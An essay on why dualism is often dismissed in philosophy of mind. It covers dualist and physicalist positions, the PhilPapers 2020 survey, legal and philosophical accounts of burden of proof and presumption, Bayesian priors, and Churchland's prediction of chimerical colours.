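# Why dualism is dismissed in philosophy of mind: failed explanations and the burden of proof

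## Dualism, physicalism and what it means to dismiss a view

Dualism is the view that the mind, or at least conscious experience, is something over and above the physical. Its main rival is physicalism, also called materialism, which holds that everything concrete is physical or follows necessarily from what is physical. Most Western philosophers from antiquity until well into the modern era were dualists of some kind. Dualists are now a minority, but many of their opponents don't claim to have refuted them. Instead, they say that dualism has explained nothing or that the burden of proof is on dualists, and then turn to other work. How good these reasons are depends on what exactly the two sides disagree about and on what it means to dismiss a view.

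### The positions

Suppose someone stubs a toe. Nerves carry a signal to the brain, a pattern of neural activity (call it N) follows, and the person feels pain. Dualists and physicalists both accept that N occurs, and both can accept that N and the pain always go together. They disagree about how the two are related.

A physicalist thinks that N and the other physical facts are enough to guarantee the pain. This view has several versions. Identity theorists hold that the pain is N. Functionalists hold that pain is, roughly, whatever inner state registers damage and makes the creature wince and pull away, and that in human beings this state is N. Eliminativists deny that there is any consciousness of the kind dualists want explained.

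A substance dualist thinks that the pain belongs to a mind, which is a non-physical thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, last revised 2025) distinguishes two traditional senses of "substance": something that can exist by itself, and a single thing that persists through time. Plato, Augustine and Descartes seem to have thought the mind was a substance in both senses, which is why they could suppose that it outlives the body. One can also think the mind is a substance only in the second sense, as a single immaterial subject that could not exist on its own.

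Property dualists don't posit the extra thing, but they say that the brain has the nonphysical property of hurting as well as ordinary physical properties such as N. Gertler, in *Dualism*, uses a metaphor to explain how this differs from physicalism. Once God had created the basic physical entities and the laws that govern them, photosynthesis and the orbits of the planets required no further work. Property dualists think that to get pain, God also had to lay down psychophysical laws, which are laws of nature that link physical states to experiences and that many dualists regard as basic. N always brings pain under those laws, but without them there could have been a world with N where a stubbed toe did not hurt.

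Some philosophers use "property dualism" for a weaker claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "predicate dualism". No description in the language of physics could replace the word "hurricane", because hurricanes differ so much in their make-up, yet each hurricane is only a physical event. A physicalist can say the same about the word "pain". The property dualists discussed here make the stronger claim that a complete physical description of even a single case of pain leaves out something real.

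### What dualists offer as evidence

In 1983 Joseph Levine gave the name "explanatory gap" to the apparent impossibility of seeing why a given brain process should come with a given experience. Gertler contrasts pain with water to show why dualists give this gap so much weight. Lukewarm water takes the shape of its glass, while an ice cube keeps its own, because the bonds between H2O molecules are tighter at lower temperatures. Anyone who follows this explanation can see how the lower-level facts fix the behaviour, and stops wondering why ice behaves as it does. Pain seems different. Even if neuroscientists knew everything about the structure and workings of a brain state N, and knew that it always accompanies pain, one could still wonder why N comes with pain rather than a tickle or nothing at all. Dualists take this as a sign that the physical facts do not fix the experience. Hedda Hassel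 Mørch, in an introduction to non-physicalist theories, similarly writes that neuroscience supplies correlations between brain states and experiences, but that it is hard to see how it could explain why those correlations hold.

Two arguments against physicalism build on this puzzlement. In the knowledge argument, published in 1982, Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learnt every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts about experience are not physical facts.

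The zombie argument is prominent today because of David Chalmers, who defended it at length in 1996. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a human being but with no experience at all. If we can conceive of such a creature without contradiction, and if that is good evidence that it is possible, then the physical facts do not necessitate experience and physicalism is false.

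Both arguments move from premises about what someone can know or conceive to a conclusion about what exists. Many physicalists accept the premises but deny that the conclusion follows. They can say, for instance, that the explanatory gap is only a gap in our understanding. Whoever is right, dualists have given reasons for their view, and a critic who sets the view aside also sets aside those reasons.

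### From official doctrine to minority view

Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, called a broadly Cartesian view of mind and body the "official doctrine" and reported that most philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers accepted it with minor reservations. He argued against this view, saying that it rested on what he called a category mistake. He compared the dualist to a visitor who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the University is. The visitor takes the University for another building, when it is only the way the buildings he has seen are organised. In Ryle's view, the dualist likewise takes the mind for another thing alongside the body.

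Arthur Lovejoy predicted in 1930 that historians would remember the previous quarter-century for its "Great Revolt against Dualism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But dualism's critics did not yet have a stable alternative. Behaviourists proposed that to be in a mental state is to behave, or to be disposed to behave, in certain ways. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, Place (1956) accepted this account of believing and wanting, but saw an "intractable residue" in sensations and mental images, which do seem to be inner processes. He proposed that they are processes in the brain. He meant this as a "reasonable scientific hypothesis", as the claim that lightning is a motion of electric charges once was. So the fact that people can describe their pains while knowing nothing about brains did not count against it.

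Place saw that correlation alone would not establish the hypothesis. The tides correlate with the phases of the moon, but nobody concludes that a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. He suggested that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific set, together with the relevant theory, explains why people make the everyday set. Physiologists would therefore have to use what happens in the brain to explain why people report the experiences they do. Three years later, in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) defended much the same thesis against a list of objections. Modern forms of materialism became the leading view over the following decades. Historians disagree about why. David Papineau's explanation is that by then there was good evidence that physical events have sufficient physical causes, even inside living bodies.

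Dualism never disappeared. The neuroscientists Wilder Penfield and John Eccles defended it in the second half of the twentieth century, as did several philosophers of religion. Jackson's argument of 1982 and Chalmers's book of 1996 then brought property dualism back into the mainstream on non-religious grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common opinion since about 2000 has been that substance dualism is no longer respectable but property dualism deserves to be taken seriously, though several philosophers dispute that ranking. Of the revival's two leading figures, Jackson had become a materialist by 2003, and Chalmers wrote in 2016 that he now preferred substance dualism to property dualism.

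The best count of current opinion comes from a survey that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran in autumn 2020. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the options on consciousness as "functionalism, eliminativism, dualism, panpsychism, or identity theory?" (Panpsychists hold that mentality is a basic and widespread feature of matter.) About 1,000 people answered this question, of whom 22 per cent accepted or leaned towards dualism and 8 per cent panpsychism. The usual figure for physicalism, 51 per cent, is the sum of the other three options, and it may count some people twice because respondents could endorse more than one. Physicalism had almost the same share, 52 per cent, on a separate question that was put to everyone and offered only physicalism and non-physicalism.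 Non-physicalism had 32 per cent, and the rest chose neither.

The figure for dualism is probably a little high. Most people who saw the consciousness question had volunteered to answer extra questions, and when the organisers corrected for this and for respondents' gender and specialism, dualism's share fell from 19 to 15 per cent (counting those who skipped the question). But the dualists' starting points are far more popular than their conclusion. Some 62 per cent agreed that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, roughly the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all. Zombies were conceivable but impossible according to 37 per cent, possible according to 24 per cent, and inconceivable according to only 16 per cent. Support for physicalism barely changed between 2009 and 2020, going from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent in the departments the organisers could compare.

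Numbers like these affect how philosophers argue. In *What do philosophers believe?*, their report on the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) observed that a widely accepted view requires less argument than an unpopular one, and gave physicalism and dualism as their example. However, we cannot tell from a majority alone which of at least four possible attitudes its members take to the minority view.

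### Four attitudes to dualism

One way to dismiss dualism is to claim that it has been refuted. Ryle hoped to prove it "entirely false, and false not in detail but in principle". Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that its conflict with the conservation of energy is "widely regarded as the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". Vallicella quotes this passage in *The Spook Stuff Chronicles* and replies that the objection is inconclusive. A refutation needs premises more secure than the view it overturns, and it must apply to every version of that view. Attempts to refute dualism tend to have trouble with the second requirement. If a non-physical mind could not move matter without breaking a law of physics, that would be a serious problem for interactionists, who think that mind and body act on each other. It would not be a problem for epiphenomenalists, who hold that brain events cause experiences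 and that experiences have no physical effects.

Or someone may think dualism is improbable and give it a low credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1). Smart is a clear example. He called the dualist's hypothesis "perfectly intelligible" and thought that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, but he favored materialism because it is simpler. An argument of this sort compares two views, so it can fail by misjudging either one. Smart made his conclusion conditional on there being no cogent philosophical argument for dualism, and he spent most of his paper replying to candidate arguments. He was least confident that he had answered the objection that sensations, even if they are brain processes, have qualities beyond those of brain processes, which is more or less property dualism.

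To dismiss dualism is to set it aside as not worth serious credence or further work, without claiming to have refuted it. Dennett wrote in 1978 that dualism was "not a serious view to contend with" and was more of a cliff over which to push one's opponents. The attitude is still current. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, places substance dualism under the heading "methodological exclusion". The usual grounds for dismissal are that dualists have produced no results, or that nobody can see how to investigate their claims. These can be good reasons to work on something else even if dualism is true. Research into a past event that left no traces would be hopeless, for example, but the event still happened. The lack of results justifies giving dualism little credence only with the further premise that a true view would have had more to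 show by now. Conversely, a view with a credence of 0.1 may be well worth spending a career on if enough depends on whether it is true.

The ancient Sceptics instead aimed to suspend judgement about the mind, which means considering the question and then neither believing nor disbelieving an answer. Someone who defends this has to argue that the reasons on the two sides roughly balance, or that all of them are too weak to settle the question. Showing that the arguments for dualism fail isn't enough, because their failure would be a reason not to believe dualism, but not a reason to suspend judgement rather than disbelieve it. A philosopher with a credence of 0.2 in dualism and 0.7 in physicalism isn't neutral, since she favours physicalism, but she hasn't refuted dualism and may still think it worth her time.

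People easily move from one of these attitudes to another, most often from "dualists have not proved their case" to "dualism is not worth considering". Whether that move is justified depends on three questions. Does a record of failed explanations make dualism less likely to be true, or only less rewarding to work on? Do dualists have a burden of proof, a requirement to give reasons, that physicalists don't have? If neither side can persuade the other, should a reasonable person be neutral between them?

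## What a burden of proof is and who can bear it

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the law. Cargile pointed out in *On the Burden of Proof* (1997) that a judge originally decided which claims the court would accept as true and which party had to prove the others. Courts need such a rule because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so it loses if nobody proves anything. Philosophers who place the burden of proof on dualists are suggesting that the debate about the mind has a similar default, so that physicalism wins if dualists can't prove their case.

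Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, traced the imbalance in criminal law to the consequences of mistakes. Courts have to reconstruct past events from uncertain evidence, so they will sometimes make mistakes, and in law, convicting an innocent person is a worse injustice than freeing a guilty one. The burden can also shift during a trial. For example, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove that he was insane at the time.

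Jurors learn nothing from this about how likely it is that the defendant did it. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, pointed out that juries decide whether the prosecution has proved the defendant's guilt, not whether he is in fact innocent, so an acquittal leaves open whether he committed the crime. He also doubted that jurors could make themselves believe in a stranger's innocence with no evidence either way. If they went by the statistics, they would lean towards guilt, since roughly 80 per cent of people who go to trial are convicted. On Laudan's reading, the presumption of innocence requires jurors to ignore that figure and start from the obvious fact that they have not yet seen any proof.

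If Laudan is right, the legal analogy supports a weaker conclusion than physicalists want. A jury that found dualism "not proved" would not have found it false, or even improbable.

### Equal burdens in the search for truth

Textbooks on critical thinking often teach that one side in almost any argument has the burden of proof. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) think, in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, that this mistake comes from treating trials and formal debates as typical arguments. They start from the principle that an unequal burden is legitimate only if it helps a practice achieve its aim. Trials and debates meet this condition because their main aim is something other than truth.

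In a debating competition, an argument stands until the other team rebuts it. Under one debating society's guidelines, adjudicators may not penalise an error that the other team missed. This is a good way to compare debaters but would be an absurd way to find out whether an argument is sound. Courts care more about the facts, but they will exclude good evidence to serve other aims. When police in New Zealand found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, a campaigner for marijuana law reform, the judge ruled the search unreasonable and dismissed the charge. A court that wanted only the truth could have admitted the evidence and dealt with the police separately.

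Dare and Kingsbury say much the same about safety. They think it is better for a hundred gutters to go uncleaned than for one gutter-cleaner to fall, so a handyman who needs to borrow a ladder can ask its owner for an assurance that it is safe, and can refuse to climb it without showing that it is dangerous.

Philosophy and science do aim at truth, or at least at some substitute, such as theories that fit the observations. An unequal burden there means that one view needs less evidence than its rival, and Dare and Kingsbury argue that this does not generally help anyone find out which view is true. Their example is the history of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved, but the organisers of an Australian conference rejected their work while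 accepting 59 of the 67 papers submitted. A double-blind trial supported the bacterial theory in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors demanded too much evidence for the new theory because they treated the old one as the default.

They concede that a doctor could reasonably want strong evidence before changing a prescription, because the existing treatments were safe and healed most ulcers, while the antibiotics had side effects. This is a reason for caution about what to prescribe, but it does not make it any less likely that bacteria cause ulcers.

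A new theory needs as much evidence as an established one. It can seem to need more because, as Dare and Kingsbury argue, defenders of the established theory have usually done their share of the work already and can cite the results. A consensus is a convenient shorthand for that evidence but adds nothing to it. So a physicalist who appeals to the majority in the 2020 PhilPapers survey should be able to say what evidence the majority has.

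Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions where an unequal burden helps to bring out the truth, and they describe two. The buyer of a used car has to find out what is wrong with it, because the seller knows more but has a motive to keep quiet. Taxpayers have to prove their own income because they hold the records. Neither exception seems to fit dualism, because dualists and physicalists read the same neuroscience, have their own experiences to consult, and are not withholding evidence from each other.

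### Having evidence and having to give it

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, defend unequal burdens by distinguishing two meanings of "burden of proof". An *attitudinal* burden is a requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes. A *dialectical* burden is a requirement to give evidence during a discussion or inquiry. They compare the distinction to visa rules, under which a foreigner may need a visa to be in the United States but only has to show it on certain occasions, such as when she lands at Newark airport.

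When truth is the only aim, they agree with Dare and Kingsbury that attitudinal burdens are equal. Evidence that raises someone's credence in a claim lowers her credence in its denial by the same amount, so she can't reasonably demand a stricter standard for one than for the other. Attitudinal burdens become unequal only when a belief guides a choice and a mistake in one direction would be worse than a mistake in the other, as in the handyman's case. But if a driver who is late for an appointment comes to an unexpected fork in the road, a wrong turn to the left would be no worse than a wrong turn to the right, so she should treat evidence for the two directions alike.

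Aijaz and colleagues think that dialectical burdens, on the other hand, are often unequal even among people who want only the truth. Nobody has time to argue for everything. If a stranger says his name is Chris, it is pointless to demand proof without some reason for doubt. If someone claims to have achieved cold fusion, it makes sense to ask her for evidence before trying to refute her. And if a taxpayer has his receipts, the quickest way to settle his income is for him to produce them.

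The cold fusion case shows how much the two papers have in common. Dare and Kingsbury can say that the physicists who doubt the announcement need evidence too, and that they gathered it long ago. Aijaz and colleagues can agree and add that the physicists needn't go through that evidence again every time someone makes such an announcement.

But the second paper implies that a person can be free of any duty to argue for a claim even when he lacks good grounds for it. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of someone, normally reliable, who reports that it is raining after a careless look out of the window. Anyone who wants to dispute the report still has to speak up first. So he may lack an argument even if others are not entitled to demand one. Likewise, a physicalist who picked up the view from her teachers may be free to assume it in most conversations, but that freedom is not evidence for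 physicalism.

Dialectical burdens also depend on what a discussion is for. Aijaz and colleagues retell a story in which a man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did so himself, and the man accused him of lying. If the bystanders only want to know whether such a thing is possible, they can take a great pianist's word for it. But if the aim is for Steuermann and his accuser to agree, Steuermann has to offer some evidence, perhaps by playing some twelve-tone music from memory.

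A neuroscientist can write a paper about pain pathways without mentioning dualism. If she joins an argument with dualists about whether dualism is true, she has to give reasons like everyone else. Saying that dualism is too outlandish to deserve a reply won't help her much. Aijaz and colleagues think that someone who makes an outlandish claim may only need to show that it merits attention, not prove it, before both sides have the same burden. Physicalists have spent decades responding to the knowledge argument and the zombie argument, which suggests that dualists have at least shown that their view merits attention.

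### Presumptions

A presumption is a claim that stands without support until someone gives a reason against it. Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, gave the classic account in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He thought of a presumption more as a position that one side already holds and may keep until the other side brings a sufficient reason, and he denied that having a presumption in its favour means a claim is probably true. Whately advised anyone with a presumption on his side not to rush to offer weak arguments of his own, just as an army should not leave a fort it can easily hold. This is good tactical advice, but it has no bearing on who is right.

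Later writers have tied presumptions more closely to reasons. For the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a presumption is "our most plausible candidate for truth". Walton was more interested in people who have to act without enough evidence. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should presume that it is. *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović 2020) treats these as two kinds of presumption. *Cognitive* presumptions rest on plausibility, like the presumption that the Earth is round in an argument with a member of the Flat Earth Society. *Practical* presumptions rest on the need to decide quickly and avoid the greater harm.

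A presumption in favour of physicalism would presumably have to be either practical or cognitive. It makes a poor practical presumption, because people rarely have to decide urgently whether pain is a brain process, and it isn't clear whether wrongly accepting physicalism or wrongly rejecting it would do more harm. It could be a cognitive presumption if something made physicalism the most plausible candidate, as satellite photographs and much else do for a round Earth. But a physicalist who can say what that is doesn't need the presumption.

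More generally, philosophers want presumptions because arguments have to start somewhere. If people had to support every claim that anyone challenged, and then every claim they used as support, they would never finish. Rescher, among others, uses presumptions to stop this regress. That seems a good reason to exempt claims that both sides accept from needing support, such as the claim that certain brain events accompany pain, but it is a bad reason to exempt the claim in dispute.

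Suppose, then, that neither side has a presumption in its favor and that both have the burden of proof. Cargile's problem arises if both fail to meet it. In a trial, the party with the burden loses if it fails to prove its case. By the same rule, if physicalists and dualists both fail to prove their views, each side may assume that the other's view is false without having disproved it.

One way out is to stop inferring that a claim is false from the fact that nobody has proved it. Walton points out that this inference is sometimes reasonable. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a Soviet spy, it is plausible that he isn't one. But the inference depends on how thorough the search was, since a spy would probably have left some trace, and not on who had the burden of proof. The other way out is to place the burden on one side only, which requires a rule for deciding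 which side bears it.

### Rules for placing the burden

The best-known rule is that whoever asserts must prove. Taken literally, it puts the burden on both sides, because dualists and physicalists each assert a view. Bodlović describes three ways people have read the rule so that it puts the burden on only one side.

On the first reading, the burden falls on whoever opens the discussion. Place and Smart would then have borne it in the 1950s when they argued for the identity theory, and Chalmers in 1996 when he presented the zombie argument. The burden could therefore pass from one side to the other without any change in the evidence.

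On the second reading, the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim. Dualists say that something non-physical exists and physicalists deny it, so dualists seem to have the burden. But the identity theory is also a positive claim, since it says what pain is. The usual defence of this reading is that nobody can prove a negative. Several philosophers, including Cargile, have replied that people often can. For example, it is easy to prove that there is no elephant in the kitchen.

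A closely related rule places the burden on whoever posits more entities. This also counts against dualists, who add minds, or at least non-physical properties and psychophysical laws, to what physicalists already accept. But the same rule can be used against belief in matter. In a dialogue by George Berkeley, who held that only minds and their ideas exist, Hylas says he will go on believing in matter until Philonous gives him good reasons to stop. Philonous answers that the proof should come from the person who affirms that matter exists. By that standard, the burden lies on physicalists and on most dualists as well. A physicalist can argue, as Smart did, that the simpler theory is more likely to be true, but then she is giving a reason for her view and not relying on a burden of proof.

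The third reading places the burden on whoever says something controversial, so the verdict depends on who finds it controversial. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher of common sense, thought that some principles need no proof and that people regard anyone who denies them as a lunatic. If common sense is the standard, eliminativists bear the heaviest burden. Identity theorists bear some too, because people don't ordinarily think of a pain as an event in the brain. But it is just as much a part of common sense that people wince because they are in pain, and epiphenomenalists, who are dualists, have to deny this.

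A rule that places the burden of proof on whoever departs from science is a problem mainly for interactionists, who say that a non-physical mind moves the body. If physiologists have good evidence that bodily movements always have sufficient physical causes, interactionists have to explain what is left for the mind to do. Epiphenomenalists don't have this problem, because they predict the same movements as physicalists do. The rule therefore gives little reason to place the burden on them, unless "science" includes the philosophical claim that everything is physical.

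Another rule favours dualists. William Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, holds that anyone who says something is impossible owes an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious. Most physicalists are committed to saying that zombies are impossible. This can't be very obvious, because few of the philosophers in the 2020 survey found zombies inconceivable, so by Lycan's rule the burden is on physicalists. But the possibility of zombies is a premise of the dualists' argument, and they can't establish it just by observing that nobody has shown zombies to be impossible.

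People could easily choose one of these rules because they like its verdict. When asked how to tell which side has the burden of proof, Heck (2013) answered, "The other guy has the burden of proof." Heck was serious, and knew of no reasonable way to tell who ought to have it. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) looks to the law for help and considers rules based on the form of a claim, on degrees of belief and on consequences. He similarly concludes that none of them helps. Unlike Heck, he regrets this, because he thinks philosophers need rules about the burden of proof to resolve many of their classic disputes.

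### From burdens to prior credences

Heck (2017) suggests that when philosophers say their opponents have the burden of proof, they are usually talking about which position is more plausible to begin with. If so, they can say it more precisely with probabilities.

Let *p* be someone's credence in dualism before she considers some piece of evidence, and let *t* be the credence at which she would regard the case for dualism as made. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if dualism is true than if dualism is false. Odds are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial, so she starts with odds of p/(1−p) and needs odds of t/(1−t). By Bayes's theorem, evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. To get from *p* to *t*, she therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of

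[t/(1−t)] × [(1−p)/p].

Suppose *t* is 0.9, so the first factor is 9. If she starts with a credence of 0.5, the second factor is 1, and she needs evidence that is 9 times as probable if dualism is true as if it is false. If she starts at 0.1, the second factor is also 9, and the evidence must be 81 times as probable. This is the same idea as the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

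The same threshold applies to the denial of dualism. Someone who starts at 0.1 already has a credence of 0.9 in that denial, so she needs no further evidence for it. This is how one side can have much more work to do even though the standard is the same for both, as Dare and Kingsbury said about established theories. It also disposes of Cargile's problem. A person whose credence in dualism is 0.6 has not reached 0.9 for dualism or for its denial, and she has no licence to assume that either is false. (Even if she did come to reject dualism, she would not have to become a physicalist, since Berkeley rejected both.)

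The formula also separates how bad an error would be from how likely the claim is. A commenter on Laudan's post worked through a case in which convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. At a probability of guilt of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.01 × 99 from convicting and 0.99 × 1 from acquitting. These are equal, so the jury should convict only above 0.99. Making a wrongful conviction worse raises *t* without changing *p*. Similarly, someone who thinks it would be embarrassing or harmful to accept dualism by mistake has a reason to demand more evidence before acting on it, but not a reason to think it improbable.

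The same commenter warned jurors against using evidence twice. If the indictment already makes them suspicious, they cannot then treat the evidence behind it as new. A physicalist would make the same mistake if she started with a credence of 0.1 in dualism because neuroscience has been so successful, then cited that success again to go lower.

Suppose two philosophers agree that the arguments for dualism together have a likelihood ratio of 20. One starts with a probability of 0.5 for dualism, ends up at about 0.95, and says that dualists have met their burden of proof. The other starts at 0.1, ends up at about 0.69, and says that they haven't. They agree about the strength of the evidence and use the same threshold, so their disagreement is about where to start. Each needs reasons for her starting point, and "the burden of proof is on dualists" can't be one of them, because the low starting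 point was supposed to explain why the burden was there.

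## The charge that dualism explains nothing

A philosopher who starts with a low credence in dualism needs a reason for it, and many physicalists would give the same one: dualists have never explained anything. Paul Churchland (2013), in *Matter and Consciousness*, a textbook that first came out in 1984, made this complaint part of his case against dualism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neuroscientists can explain a great deal about the mind by describing the brain.
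2. Dualists can explain almost nothing about it by appealing to something non-physical.
3. Other things being equal, we should prefer the view that explains more.
4. So we should prefer physicalism to dualism.

Churchland charges that dualists can't explain anything with non-physical minds, even if we grant that such minds exist. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, Lycan (2009) distinguishes this charge from the complaint that nobody needs non-physical minds to explain any publicly known fact.

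Churchland also argued from what he called neural dependence. Suppose that reasoning, emotion and consciousness took place in something separate from the brain, which used the brain only to receive sensations and carry out decisions. Brain damage should then leave reasoning and emotion more or less intact, just as a fault on a telephone line doesn't make the person at the other end irrational. In fact, brain damage often impairs both. Churchland thought this came close to refuting substance dualism. Lycan (2012) points out in *Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?* that Churchland exempted property dualism, because property dualists also think that all mental activity takes place in the brain.

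Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, quotes three later versions of the charge and replies to them as a substance dualist. Nancey Murphy, a non-reductive physicalist, goes through the mind's faculties one at a time. She says scientists have shown how specific faculties once attributed to the soul depend on physical processes, so there is no longer any need to posit a soul. She admits that nobody can prove dualism false, because a dualist can always say that soul and brain are merely correlated, so she dismisses it as having "little justification" without claiming to refute it.

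The other two versions come from chapters in *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism*, which appeared in 2018. Ian Ravenscroft regards the charge as the most serious objection to substance dualism, and he compares it with "physicalist theories of the mind" rather than with neuroscience. Tim Bayne applies the charge to consciousness, which is where dualists think they are strongest. He says that physicalists have a solid record of explaining problems about consciousness and some prospect of explaining more, while substance dualists "offer no answer to these questions". (How much a past record tells us about the future is a separate issue.)

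### An impossible blue

Dualists often say that no physical theory could predict what an experience is like. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland tried to predict how people would experience what he called chimerical colours, which people can see but no physical surface could have.

He started from a standard model of colour vision, the opponent-process model of Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to short, medium and long wavelengths. They send signals to three types of opponent cell, in which signals from different cones pull against each other. If S, M and L are the activity levels of the cones and B is the brightness of the surroundings, all on a scale from 0 to 100, the levels of the opponent cells are:

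- blue/yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2
- green/red = 50 + (L − M)/2
- white/black = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

Levels above 50 stand for yellow, red and white, and levels below 50 for blue, green and black. Three numbers therefore specify a colour, and middle grey is (50, 50, 50). Churchland hypothesizes that a sensation of colour is identical to a pattern of activity in these cells.

The model accounts for ordinary after-images. If someone stares at a red circle for twenty seconds, the activity of her green/red cells starts at about 95 but falls to about 55 as the cells tire. When she then looks at a grey surface, their activity should be 50, but fatigue still lowers it by 40, to 10. This is the level for green, so she sees a green circle.

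Tired cells can also produce combinations that cones alone could never produce. Suppose she stares at yellow and then looks at black, which is normally (50, 50, 0). If her blue/yellow cells are 40 points below normal, the result is (10, 50, 0). Without fatigue, a blue/yellow level of 10 would require S to be at least 80, and then the white/black level couldn't fall below about 13. So if Churchland's hypothesis is right, she should see a blue as dark as the darkest black. No surface can look like that, because a surface has to be a little lighter than black to look blue.

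Churchland reports seeing exactly this, although he warns that people may at first be tempted to judge the patch lighter than its black surround. The model also predicts that as this after-image fades, it should become less blue but stay just as dark, because only the blue/yellow cells are recovering. Someone who stares at white and then looks at blue should see a similar colour that gets lighter but stays blue. Other combinations should produce a green that seems to glow, or an orange more vivid than any orange surface.

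The evidence for this is fairly informal. Churchland counted 2,809 combinations of a colour to stare at and a background to look at afterwards, and he tested 280 of them on himself. He found the model strikingly accurate, but said visual psychologists should test chimerical colours properly on people who don't know what to expect.

Suppose they did and the predictions held up. Churchland would then have shown that a physical theory can predict something about the quality of experiences, including ones nobody had in mind when designing the theory. That would be a real success, and dualists who said it was impossible would be wrong. But Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could work out from the equations that the after-image is like blue in hue and like black in darkness and still not know what blue looks like. Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal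 Properties*, similarly concludes from research on human vision that the science explains some facts about how things appear to us but doesn't close the explanatory gap about how experiences feel.

A dualist can also accept the result without changing her view. To get his predictions, Churchland needs the model of the cells and an assumption that connects patterns of activity with sensations. He assumes that they are identical. A property dualist can assume a psychophysical law instead, under which each pattern causes a sensation and similar patterns cause similar sensations. She will then predict the same impossible blue, and she will expect it to fade in the same way. (Whether such a law would explain the sensation is another matter.)

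In one of the senses of novelty that Havrilla (2013) considers in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, a result is novel if rival theories make it improbable or can't explain it. Havrilla points out that chimerical colours would be novel in this sense if dualists had to think them improbable. Dualists don't seem to have any reason to think that. The result may still favour Churchland's theory slightly, because the dualist's law might have held for ordinary colours and failed for chimerical ones. But anyone who accepted the law for ordinary colours would probably have expected it to continue to hold, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

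Churchland anticipated the complaint that he had only found a correlation. He replied that if the pattern and the sensation are one thing with two names, it makes no sense to ask why they go together, just as it makes no sense to ask why snow always turns up with *neige*. He is right if they are identical, but the dualist denies that they are. Churchland says that the match between patterns and sensations doesn't entail that they are identical, so Moreland is wrong to read him as claiming that the success of the predictions entails physicalism. Churchland's reason for identifying them is how much the identity would unify. That is partly an appeal to simplicity, which needs a separate defence.

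Moreland's account of how a dualist could predict chimerical colours is weak. He suggests that she interview people about their experiences and draw conclusions from their answers. Interviews would tell her about the colours after somebody had seen them, but to predict them she would have to appeal to the opponent cells, as Churchland does.

### Who gets the credit for neuroscience?

Lycan, who had been a materialist for forty years when he wrote *Giving Dualism its Due*, accepts that neuroscience explains a great deal and that dualism explains hardly anything. He thinks the comparison is misplaced, because dualism competes with materialism, a philosophical theory, and not with a science. Materialism doesn't explain much by itself either. The claim that everything is physical doesn't explain why a red circle leaves a green after-image. Churchland's argument therefore needs another premise,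 that physicalists may count neuroscientists' explanations as their own.

Neuroscientists rarely take sides. *Materialism*, a survey of the mind-body problem, observes that nobody can find the answer in a neuroscience textbook or journal, because neuroscientists choose their words so cautiously. The phrase "brain areas involved in pain processing", for instance, leaves open whether the pain is what happens in those areas. Suppose, to take Moreland's example, that people whose mirror neurons are damaged can't feel empathy. A physicalist can say that empathy is the firing of those neurons, a property dualist that it is a non-physical state of the brain that depends on the firing, and a substance dualist that it is a state of the soul that depends on the firing as long as the soul has a body. No brain scan would show which of them was right. Moreland thinks this is why John Eccles, Roger Sperry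 and Francis Crick, three Nobel laureates who knew the same neuroscience, could be a substance dualist, a property dualist and a physicalist respectively.

Ravenscroft compares dualism with physicalist theories, not with neuroscience, so his version of the charge depends on which parts of those theories explain the mind. Functionalists, for example, explain mental states by their causes and effects. Lycan notes that functionalism doesn't strictly entail materialism, and that he knew of one philosopher who was both a functionalist and a dualist. If a dualist can accept the functionalist explanation without accepting that everything is physical, that explanation gives physicalism little support.

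Physicalists have a better claim to credit if their view has helped scientists make discoveries. Havrilla describes work by Robert McCauley and William Bechtel, who think scientists often start their research by proposing that a mental process is identical to a neural one, as a way of finding out more about both. On their account, the proposed identity gains support when it leads to better predictions and explanations. This seems a fair reason to value the hypothesis, though a dualist looking for the neural causes of pain could probably have done many of the same experiments.

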